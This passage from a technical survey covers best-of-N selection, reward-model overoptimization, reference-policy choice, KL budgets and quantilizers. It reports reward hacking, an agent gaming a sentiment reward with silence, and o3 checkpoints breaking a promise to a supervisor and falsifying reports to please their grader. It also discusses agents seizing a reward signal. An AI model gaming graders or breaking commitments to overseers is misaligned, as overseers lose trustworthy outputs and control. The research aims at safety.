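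*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured true quality using questions with known answers, rather than a reward model or a formula as in the previous two experiments. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small open reward model picked one. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). At 512 answers per question, accuracy had fallen from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard.

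Yu and colleagues suspected that the reward model was overrating answers unlike those it had learned from. To test this, they added a penalty on unusual answers, which they call *caution*. It works in three steps:

1. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The training answers came from the drafting model itself, on GSM8K training questions.
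2. When a new answer arrives, the predictor's error measures how unusual the answer is. The error tends to be small on familiar kinds of answers and large on unfamiliar ones.
3. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

The predictor needs no labels of correctness. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model, at its peak | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
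|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution recovered slightly more than the whole loss in accuracy on GSM8K, and between half and two-thirds of the loss on the other two benchmarks, which the predictor was not trained on. Accuracy still declined in every case, but more slowly. On GSM8K, for example, it peaked at 82.6% with caution and then fell to 81.1%.

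These results support the idea that reward models fail on atypical answers. So does a comparison in which the predictor learned to imitate a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model. That version reached at most 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512, while caution reached 81.0%, so the penalty works better when it measures what is unusual for the reward model being used.

The last column of the table complicates this account, because on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. The reward model may have been of little use on those questions at any N.

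Formatting also explains part of the loss. The GSM8K prompt required the model to end with its answer after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues found that many overrated answers didn't follow this format. They note that on easier problems most answers are correct but some break the format, and that caution filters those out. A simple format check might therefore have recovered some of the loss, but it would not have recovered all of it, because the overrated answers they print also contain real mistakes, such as treating a monthly interest rate as an annual one.

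### When quality does not fall

Drawing more samples never lowers accuracy when a checker passes or fails each output and picks at random among those that pass, as long as it is more likely to pass a good output than a bad one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that as the number of samples N grows, accuracy levels off at the checker's *precision*, the share of passing outputs that are correct.

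Suppose 30% of patches are correct, and the tests pass 90% of correct patches and 5% of incorrect ones. Passing patches then make up 30.5% of the total, and 88.5% of those are correct. Accuracy is 30% with one sample, 69% with 4 and 88% with 16, and it stays there. More samples only make it likelier that at least one patch passes. They can't push the choice towards patches that exploit the tests in some extreme way, because all passing patches look the same to the checker. (If the program breaks ties with a second score, such as a judge model's grade, that score's errors come back into play.)

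An exact checker passes every correct output and nothing else, so its precision is 100%, and accuracy approaches 100% as more samples are drawn, provided the reference policy has some chance of producing a correct output. A nearly exact checker can do much worse on hard problems. If one patch in 1,000 is correct, and the tests pass every correct patch and 1% of incorrect ones, only about 9% of passing patches are correct, and drawing more samples can't raise accuracy above that.

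With graded scores, quality can also keep rising if the errors are independent of true quality and have light tails. Where true quality has a maximum, Gui and colleagues show that quality still climbs slowly towards it if the errors are bell-shaped, but levels off below it if the errors become rare at an exponential rate. Heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the gain, as Kwa and colleagues also found, and quality peaks earlier when the tail is heavier. In one family of such errors, with half of all outputs correct, quality peaked at N = 5 for the heaviest tail computed and between N = 22 and N = 24 for the lightest. Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on true quality. In a simulation where errors were bell-shaped but larger on poor outputs, quality fell as N grew, even with a scorer that ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

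Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models, newer than most in earlier work. They sampled 256 answers to each question in MATH-500 and GSM8K from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four open reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and benchmark showed a statistically significant decline.

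This conflicts with what Yu and colleagues saw on GSM8K, where accuracy fell with every reward model they plotted. Both studies used one of these models, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. But the drafting models differed, Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 samples instead of 256, and one study may have required a stricter answer format. Neither study isolates the cause, so a peak sample count measured for a scorer with one drafting model may not hold with another. Schweisthal and colleagues have since collected 512 scored answers per GSM8K question, but their aim was to compare ways of choosing N from labelled outcomes.

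The format in which a reward model receives an answer can affect how accuracy changes as more samples are drawn. When Gui and colleagues gave one of their reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3, only the answer to each MATH-500 question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. When they restored the usual chat layout with a placeholder in place of the question, accuracy no longer declined significantly. The missing question therefore can't fully explain the decline, and the changed layout probably contributed.

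### Where the failures cluster, and how far the evidence reaches

In a broader check, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in the programming task, which asks for short Python functions.

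Only one of the six, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the second sample onwards. Two of these, each with 7 billion parameters, lowered it by about 17 percentage points by N = 32. The third, Nemotron-340B, lowered it by 7.6 points despite having 340 billion parameters. These results are the most worrying in the study for a coding assistant that picks patches with a reward model, though in the other seven combinations for the same task the top-scoring programs were no worse than average.

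Average quality that is still rising at the largest N tested may fall at larger N. If a scorer goes wrong only on its top 1 in 10,000 outputs, the fault can change average quality by at most about 2.5% of the full quality range at N = 256, but by up to 63% at N = 10,000. A team that has tested up to 256 samples and found no decline therefore has good reason to use 256, but not 10,000.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The drafting models with known sizes had between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, and most of the scorers were no larger. None of the language-model experiments above used a leading model of 2026 as drafter or judge. Gao's results suggest that quality peaks at a larger sample count when the scorer is better. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from work on judge models that more reasoning ability does not necessarily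 make a judge harder to overoptimize. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar problem in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

Stronger drafting models could also fail in a way that none of these curves capture. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. The fitted curves describe a model that finds the scorer's errors by chance. A model that looks for those errors would produce high-scoring bad outputs more often, so quality would peak at a smaller N.

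## Choosing the reference model

A cap on N and a divergence budget limit how far selection moves outputs from the reference policy, but not how bad the reference policy itself may be. Choosing the reference policy is therefore part of setting the limit. If the reference model deletes a user's files in one run out of 100, a cap of 16 still allows this in almost 15% of the results users receive.

### What each kind of model makes typical

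Developers usually build a chat model in stages, and the model from any stage could serve as the reference. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which predicts the next piece of mostly human-written text. Its typical outputs are like what people write, including bugs and half-finished code. Fine-tuning on example answers then produces an instruction-tuned model, which typically attempts the request in the style of the examples. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs typical, including any that score well only because they exploit flaws in the grading.

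For training, the usual choice is the instruction-tuned model. The survey *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard reference as a frozen snapshot taken after fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts this with the original form of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which measured each update against the previous version of the policy.

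A reference model from early in training can limit performance. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a penalty for diverging from its best checkpoint so far. When the penalty was for diverging from the base model instead, performance quickly deteriorated. Best-of-N has a similar problem, because it can't pick a correct patch if the reference model generates none. Most developers will therefore sample from the most capable model they have, which has usually gone through reinforcement learning already.

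When a developer replaces the reference with a newly trained model, the cap no longer counts the optimization that went into training it. Suppose a developer trains a model to reproduce its own best-of-4 outputs perfectly, then runs best-of-4 on the new model with the same scorer. The results have the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original model, although each stage kept to a cap of 4. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a similar rule for KL penalties. Training for k rounds, each with the previous round's policy as its reference, is asymptotically equivalent to training for one round with a penalty k times weaker. In experiments the proxy reward followed this rule, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with the weaker penalty, so resetting may do less damage than the equivalence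 implies.

### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model that imitates people may not be a safe reference for preventing actions those people would never take. They consider an agent that maximizes an imperfect reward while staying within a KL budget for its whole lifetime. They assume that getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to do it is to seize control of the reward signal. The reference is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people who can be trusted to avoid the bad outcomes. It considers every computable hypothesis about how those people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

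The direction of the divergence is part of the problem. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the budget keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖people) can be large even when both are small. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a 1% chance but otherwise matches them. Then KL(people‖imitator) is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, but it takes the action 1% of the time, so KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

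The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It applies when something happens for the first time:

1. For each hypothesis about the people's behaviour there is a twin, which agrees with it until the new event and afterwards pursues the reward.
2. Everything the imitator has seen fits both equally well, so the evidence can't count against the twin.
3. The twin needs a longer program, because it has to recognize the event and describe the reward. If this takes Δ extra bits, the twins together keep at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief.
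4. An agent that behaves like the twins from then on therefore uses at most 0.69Δ nats, however long it runs.

With 100 extra bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

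This argument applies much less to a single round of best-of-64 than to reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 can multiply a probability by at most 64, which makes up for only six of those 100 bits. The problem arises with large KL budgets, and with long runs over which small ones add up. Replacing KL with another distance doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that under a cap on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

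Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, both as the reference and to play a student in a chat. The agent played the teacher and earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. The agent's first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what was left. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the untrained base model's teaching was rated better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

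Ten nats is a large divergence for best-of-N, roughly that of best-of-60,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model of that behaviour. This is their judgement, since nobody can measure the divergence from the people who wrote the training text. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. Silence was simple and scored well, but its simplicity didn't come from maximizing the reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

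One commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that anyone able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, but conceded that normal behaviour isn't always safe. A reply to that said rewards may extrapolate further, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to recognize the steps towards it as normal. In a separate LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter guessed that a KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain plans, so a model could reason its way to blatant reward hacking in fluent prose. In the silent teacher case, however, even the text became strange.

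Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, any policy within a given divergence budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted people. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does not rely on closeness to an imitator. Its agent usually receives high rewards but assigns some probability to a huge loss, so its expected reward falls in unfamiliar situations, and control then passes to a trusted mentor. This proposal is also theoretical.

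A more practical option is to rely on several models instead of trusting one completely. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability that depends on the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. With three models and s = 2, the algorithm never returns an output that only one of them could have produced. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it returns no answer. The algorithm doesn't protect against faults that all the models share.

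### When the reference has learned to please its grader

A model that has gone through reinforcement learning may have learned to optimize for what the grader prefers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and similar documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second set swapped the preferences. If a model's coding style matches the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

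On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

The researchers then gave documents about honesty to an early and a late checkpoint. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

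| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Released models also get safety training, which might reduce the effect or might only teach the model what graders look for. Still, a divergence budget measured from the late checkpoint would not count any of this change, because it happened before that checkpoint.

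It also weakens the case for a low N, which assumes that outputs that fool the grader are rare. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs. At a rate of 40%, a batch of four contains at least one such output 87% of the time. If the grader used for selection rewards the same things as the training grader, that output may well be selected. A developer could reduce this risk by selecting with a different kind of check from the one used in training.

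### A baseline that is safe because it is incompetent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a limited departure from a baseline policy is better than keeping the baseline or optimizing fully. In its model, a designer gives an imperfect proxy reward to an agent that knows how the world works, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The baseline is the best policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

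They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × D(s‖b).

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The safety threshold is s, and b is slightly above the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. If a is one in a million, s is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. One human comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes, which would be hopeless to collect.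 The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses, and on the assumption that learning about one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) gives no information about the rest.

Their other main result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(agent‖baseline).

A larger λ means more optimization pressure. No matter how few bits the designer can pass on, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better expected result than the baseline, as long as baseline policies that look equally good can differ in how well they actually perform. This supports a small but nonzero budget, though it doesn't establish how small. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a developer's own proxy may not be suitable.

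The result also doesn't apply directly to language models. The baseline in the theory is harmless because it has no knowledge, but a language model can already write working code, including harmful code. A developer who keeps outputs close to those of a capable reference model needs separate evidence that the reference model is safe.

In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers changed the baseline to what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a coding assistant can be harmful at N = 1, with no selection, if the codebase would have been better without it.

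### Fixing the reference and measuring its harm rate

A cap on the sample count N means little unless the model version, system prompt and temperature stay fixed. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, for example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew every response in their training data from Qwen3-4B-Instruct at temperature 1.

Temperature matters because raising it makes unlikely choices more likely. Suppose a model makes a single choice between a safe command and a harmful one, and picks the harmful one 0.1% of the time at temperature 1.

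| Temperature | Harmful choice in one sample | Harmful choice somewhere in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 14.7% |

The last column also gives the highest rate that best-of-16 can reach. Real outputs involve many choices, so the effect of temperature on them needs testing. At very low temperatures, the candidates become nearly identical, so selecting the best one makes little difference.

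A small change to the system prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a limit on prompt edits restricts only the text, so a developer still has to test what the new prompt does. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest proxy score is also a form of selection, which a cap on the sample count N doesn't cover.

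Before choosing N, a developer should measure how often the reference policy produces harmful outputs, because best-of-N can multiply that rate by up to N. Suppose users should receive a harmful output at most once in 1,000 requests. With N = 16, the reference policy's rate must be below one in 16,000 to guarantee this. If a test finds no harmful outputs in n independent samples, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the developer needs about 48,000 samples with no harmful outputs. With N = 4, about 12,000 are enough.

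Those samples should come from ordinary requests where possible. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% or 87% of the time, depending on what it believed the grader wanted, so a test that looks like a safety test could badly underestimate the rate in normal use.

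## Picking at random from the top fraction: quantilizers

A developer who has fixed the reference policy and knows its rate of harmful outputs still has to decide how to choose among its outputs. Best-of-N always returns the output with the highest proxy score, and outputs with misleadingly high scores tend to be at the very top of the ranking. A quantilizer uses the proxy score only to discard outputs below the top fraction q, then picks at random from the rest.

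### Taylor's rule and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in *Quantilizers* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She was thinking of agents that choose actions rather than models that write text. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes an AI system that is given the task of curing cancer and lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. If the reference policy would almost never do that, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely do it either.

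To build a quantilizer, rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy score. Starting from the top, keep outputs until their reference probabilities add up to q, and discard the rest. Then draw from the kept outputs in their original proportions, so that each has probability

P(y) = Q(y)/q,

where Q(y) is its probability under the reference policy. (If the cutoff falls partway through one output's probability, that output gets whatever is left over.) At q = 1 the quantilizer is just the reference policy. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything the reference policy can produce.

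Taylor's main theorem covers costs that the score leaves out. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the minutes a developer spends repairing damage from patch y. Since no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q,

Σ P(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(y)c(y).

If ordinary patches need two minutes of repairs on average, patches picked at random from the top 10% need at most twenty minutes on average. The bound holds even if nobody knows what causes the damage.

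Best-of-N has the same guarantee, with N in place of 1/q. What sets the quantilizer apart is that no rule with this guarantee can reach a higher average proxy score. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a rule gives some output y* a probability above Q(y*)/q. Let y* be the only output with any cost. The rule then multiplies the average cost by P(y*)/Q(y*), which is more than 1/q. A rule that satisfies the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore keep all density ratios at or below 1/q.
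2. Under that cap, the highest average score comes from giving the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They do so exactly when the top fraction q is used up, which gives the quantilizer.

The rule is optimal for a developer who knows nothing about which patches are harmful, but even partial knowledge can allow a better rule, such as rejecting any patch that deletes files before ranking the rest.

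MIRI presents quantilizing as a precise form of *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A simple satisficer could build a maximizer to do its task, since the maximizer's result would meet almost any threshold. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the reference policy is.

### Choosing from a batch

A program can't rank every possible output, but it can draw N candidates and return one at random from the top qN, rounded up. With q = 0.1 and N = 50, it returns one of the five highest-scoring candidates.

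The cost guarantee holds for this version at every N. The program draws N candidates and picks one of the top m at random. A given output appears in the batch N times as often, on average, as in a single draw, and each copy that makes the top m has a 1/m chance of being picked. The output's probability therefore rises by a factor of at most N/m, which is no more than 1/q because m is qN rounded up.

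A decade after Taylor, Sriraman and Block arrived at the same sampling rule as a variant of best-of-N. They do not cite her paper. (The idea had resurfaced before: Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points to a 2017 planning method that rediscovered it independently.) Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximizes

average proxy score − R × (excess over M),

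where scores run from 0 to R. The excess is the total probability that a policy gives outputs beyond M times their reference probabilities. Moving probability past the cap can raise the average score by at most R times the amount moved, and the penalty cancels all of that gain. It therefore never pays to exceed the cap, and the best policy within it is a random pick from the top 1/M. In Taylor's terms, M = 1/q.

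Their guarantee compares the rule with any other policy a developer might want to match. It concerns win rates by true quality against the reference policy. Up to a constant factor, the rule falls short of the other policy by at most

(the other policy's excess over M) + M·ε + 1/N,

where ε measures how often the proxy score and true quality disagree about which of two reference outputs is better. A low M makes the first term large if the other policy relies on outputs that are rare under the reference policy. A high M magnifies the scorer's mistakes. N appears only in the last term, which shrinks as N grows, whereas in their bound for best-of-N the sample count also multiplies ε.

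With a quantilizer, M sets the optimization pressure, and N can be chosen according to the available compute. Increasing N makes the batch a better approximation of the exact rule, whose win rate against the reference policy by proxy score is 1 − 1/(2M). If the win rate is measured against another model, the approximation may improve more slowly, with an error term of √(M/N).

### The same cap, two different shapes

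With q = 1/16, a quantilizer makes every output in the top 6.25% 16 times as likely and never returns anything else. Best-of-16 reaches that factor only at the very top. It makes outputs at the 97th percentile about 10 times as likely and those at the 90th about 3 times, and it occasionally returns outputs from further down. The table compares these two methods with a quantilizer that matches best-of-16's win rate and a best-of-N that roughly matches the first quantilizer's KL divergence.

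| Rule | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Win rate by proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 94.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 15 | 96.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/17 | 8.5 | 2.14 | 7.5 | 94.1% |
| Best-of-42 | 42 | 2.76 | 20.3 | 97.7% |

The quantilizer has a higher win rate than best-of-N when both are held to a density-ratio cap of 16, but a lower one when both are held to about 2.77 nats of KL divergence. The density ratio matters more for rare harmful outputs, and the quantilizer has a clear advantage on that measure because it matches best-of-N's win rate with a cap of (N+1)/2, about half of best-of-N's.

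The advantage requires extra draws. With a cap of 16 and only 16 candidates, the quantilizer is the same as best-of-16, with a win rate of 94.1%. Choosing at random from the top 2 of 32 raises this to 95.5%, the top 4 of 64 to 96.2%, and the top 10 of 160 to 96.6%. A developer who knew the cutoff score could draw until one output reached it, which would take 16 draws on average, but the cutoff varies by prompt and estimating it also takes draws.

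### The scorer that one output in 100 fools

In the earlier example, one output in 100 gets the top score but is worthless, and the scorer is right about the rest, whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When N is very large and q is above 0.01, the top fraction contains all the fooling outputs and the best of the honest ones. A fooling output then reaches the user with probability 0.01/q, and

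expected true quality = (1 − 0.01/q) × (1 − (q − 0.01)/1.98).

| q | Chance of a fooling output | Average proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.984 | 0.784 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.959 | 0.859 |
| 0.14 | 7.1% | 0.939 | 0.868 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.909 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The best quantilizer, at q = 0.14, reaches 0.868, while best-of-N peaks at 0.822 with N = 10. About half of the improvement comes from returning fooling outputs less often, 7.1% of the time instead of 9.6%. The rest comes from better honest outputs, whose average quality is 0.934 instead of 0.909. Best-of-10 has the lower average because a batch of ten sometimes contains nothing very good.

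The next table fixes q at 0.14 and raises N.

| N | Quantilizer picks from the top | True quality, quantilizer | True quality, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.859 | 0.593 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.863 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 0.867 | less than 0.001 |

Sriraman and Block say that their rule's performance provably does not decay with N. Their theorem shows this only for the bound, and true quality can still fall. As long as N is no more than 1/q, the rule is just best-of-N, so N can pass the point where true quality peaks before the cap takes effect. With q = 0.05, true quality is 0.822 at N = 10, falls to 0.779 at N = 20, and is 0.784 when N is very large. The cap prevents the collapse seen with best-of-N, but true quality still drops somewhat if q is too low.

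A quantilizer also loses some quality when the scorer is good. If this scorer never overrated a bad output, best-of-N would approach a true quality of 1 as N grew, while a quantilizer with q = 0.14 would never exceed 0.93.

### When the score is too low

Taylor's theorem can also be turned into a bound on true quality. Suppose the proxy score never underrates an output and overrates the reference policy's outputs by k on average. The amount of overrating is then a cost that is never negative, so

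expected true quality ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

In the one-in-100 example, k is 0.01 and the bound is exact, because all the overrated outputs are at the top.

Carey considers scores that can also be too low. If the score can underrate an output by as much as c, the guarantee drops by a further (1/q − 1)c. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.1, this further drop is 0.9, which leaves almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee drops because underrated outputs can offset overrated ones in the reference policy's average, and selection may then keep the overrated outputs and lose the underrated ones.

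If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only the reference policy (q = 1) has any guarantee. If the score can be too low by any amount but too high only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or copying the reference policy, and any q in between does worse. Carey's analysis therefore supports quantilizing mainly when the danger is that the score is too high, which is the usual worry about a grader that patches can fool.

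MIRI mentions a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose a typical action does 100 units of unseen harm and 100 units of unseen good, which cancel out. With q = 0.1, Taylor's theorem allows the harm to rise to 1,000 units and doesn't guarantee any of the good. The bound is more useful for a patch to a small program than for an agent that acts in the world for months, because the patch's effects are easier to contain.

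Taylor's bound requires only that the amount by which the score overrates outputs have a finite average under the reference policy, not that it have an upper limit for any single output. A single disaster can be arbitrarily bad if the reference policy causes it rarely enough to keep the average low. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, wrote instead that the guarantee fails without such an upper limit.

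Rewarding typical behaviour does not give the same protection. Carey considers rules that return the single action with the highest weighted sum of score and typicality. If the actions form a continuous range, each has a reference probability of zero, so always picking the same one gives an infinite density ratio. The rule's losses then have no bound, however heavily it weights typicality.

### A maximizer with four bits

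Critics on AI-safety forums have argued that a quantilizer is only a maximizer limited to a few bits of choice. In a long, fixed list of random samples from the reference policy, one from the top fraction q should appear within roughly the first 1/q entries. Writing down its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or four bits when q = 1/16. A maximizer that can only use those bits to name a position in the list will therefore perform about as well as the quantilizer.

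This comparison fairly describes how much power the rule has. A maximizer that picks one of 16 samples is best-of-16, whose win rate is only slightly lower than the quantilizer's. The limit is still useful, because four bits are enough to choose among 16 outputs the reference policy produced by itself but far too few to specify an elaborate new plan.

How much protection this gives depends on what is in the list. A quantilizer is useful when ordinary outputs are already close to good enough. If the list contains random motor commands for a robot, nearly all of them just make the robot twitch. Getting it to make coffee would take a q so small that the quantilizer could also pick elaborate harmful plans. If the list contains attempts by people steering the robot with a joystick, and half of those attempts produce coffee, two bits (q = 0.25) are enough to do better than the average operator.

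### Rare disasters and common faults

Another objection is that quantilizing makes rare disasters more common. If the reference policy produces a disastrous output once in a million samples and the scorer ranks it near the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it once in 10,000. This hundredfold increase is the most that Taylor's theorem allows, and best-of-100 would return the disaster almost as often. But a quantilizer can match best-of-100's win rate with about half the cap, which halves the rate of very rare disasters.

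*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the objection to a language model told to write as a good and extremely capable person. As the fraction q falls, the plans improve, but the text is also more likely to come from a role the developer never wanted, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. According to the post, a quantilizer needs roughly 1/q samples to gain only about log(1/q) bits of optimization, and it is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

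One commenter replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems without a generative model underneath, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They were never supposed to make generative models safer. The same commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the trade-off, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid drawing so many samples. That would save computation, but the new model's typical outputs would already reflect the first round of selection.

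A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the distribution it is measured from. In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, RyanCarey (2021) suggests viewing models like GPT-3 as quantilizers of human writing, with q equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. For most prompts that chance is tiny, so a guarantee measured from human writing in general is very weak. A cap of 16 measured from the prompted model does not account for how far the prompt has already moved the model from human writing in general.

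A low cap also does little against common faults. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through a toy model with five possible outputs. One of its two scorers makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and selecting by that scorer lowers true reward below the starting level. An output with a probability of 0.3 becomes certain when its probability rises by a factor of only 3.3, so a cap of 16 doesn't limit it.

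Random choice cannot help if most of the top fraction is bad. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* drew a discussion about choosing a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake, but fails if every teacher drills pupils for the test as hard as possible. Quantilizing may fail in the same way if the reference model has learned to please its grader. Some critics therefore prefer explicit safety checks to random choice. A developer can also combine the two by discarding outputs that fail a check and quantilizing the rest.

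### Where q comes from

Taylor's bound holds for every q, so it doesn't determine which one a developer should use. Critics have called the choice arbitrary and worried that developers will keep lowering q for small gains in performance and notice the damage too late.

A developer who can estimate k, the average overrating, can use the true-quality bound to choose q. Halving q doubles the largest possible loss, from k/q to 2k/q. This improves the guarantee only if the average proxy score rises by more than k/q. In the one-in-100 example, going from q = 0.28 to 0.14 raises the proxy score by 0.071 and the largest possible loss by 0.036, so the guarantee improves. Going from 0.14 to 0.07 raises the score by only 0.035 and the largest possible loss by 0.071, so the guarantee gets worse.

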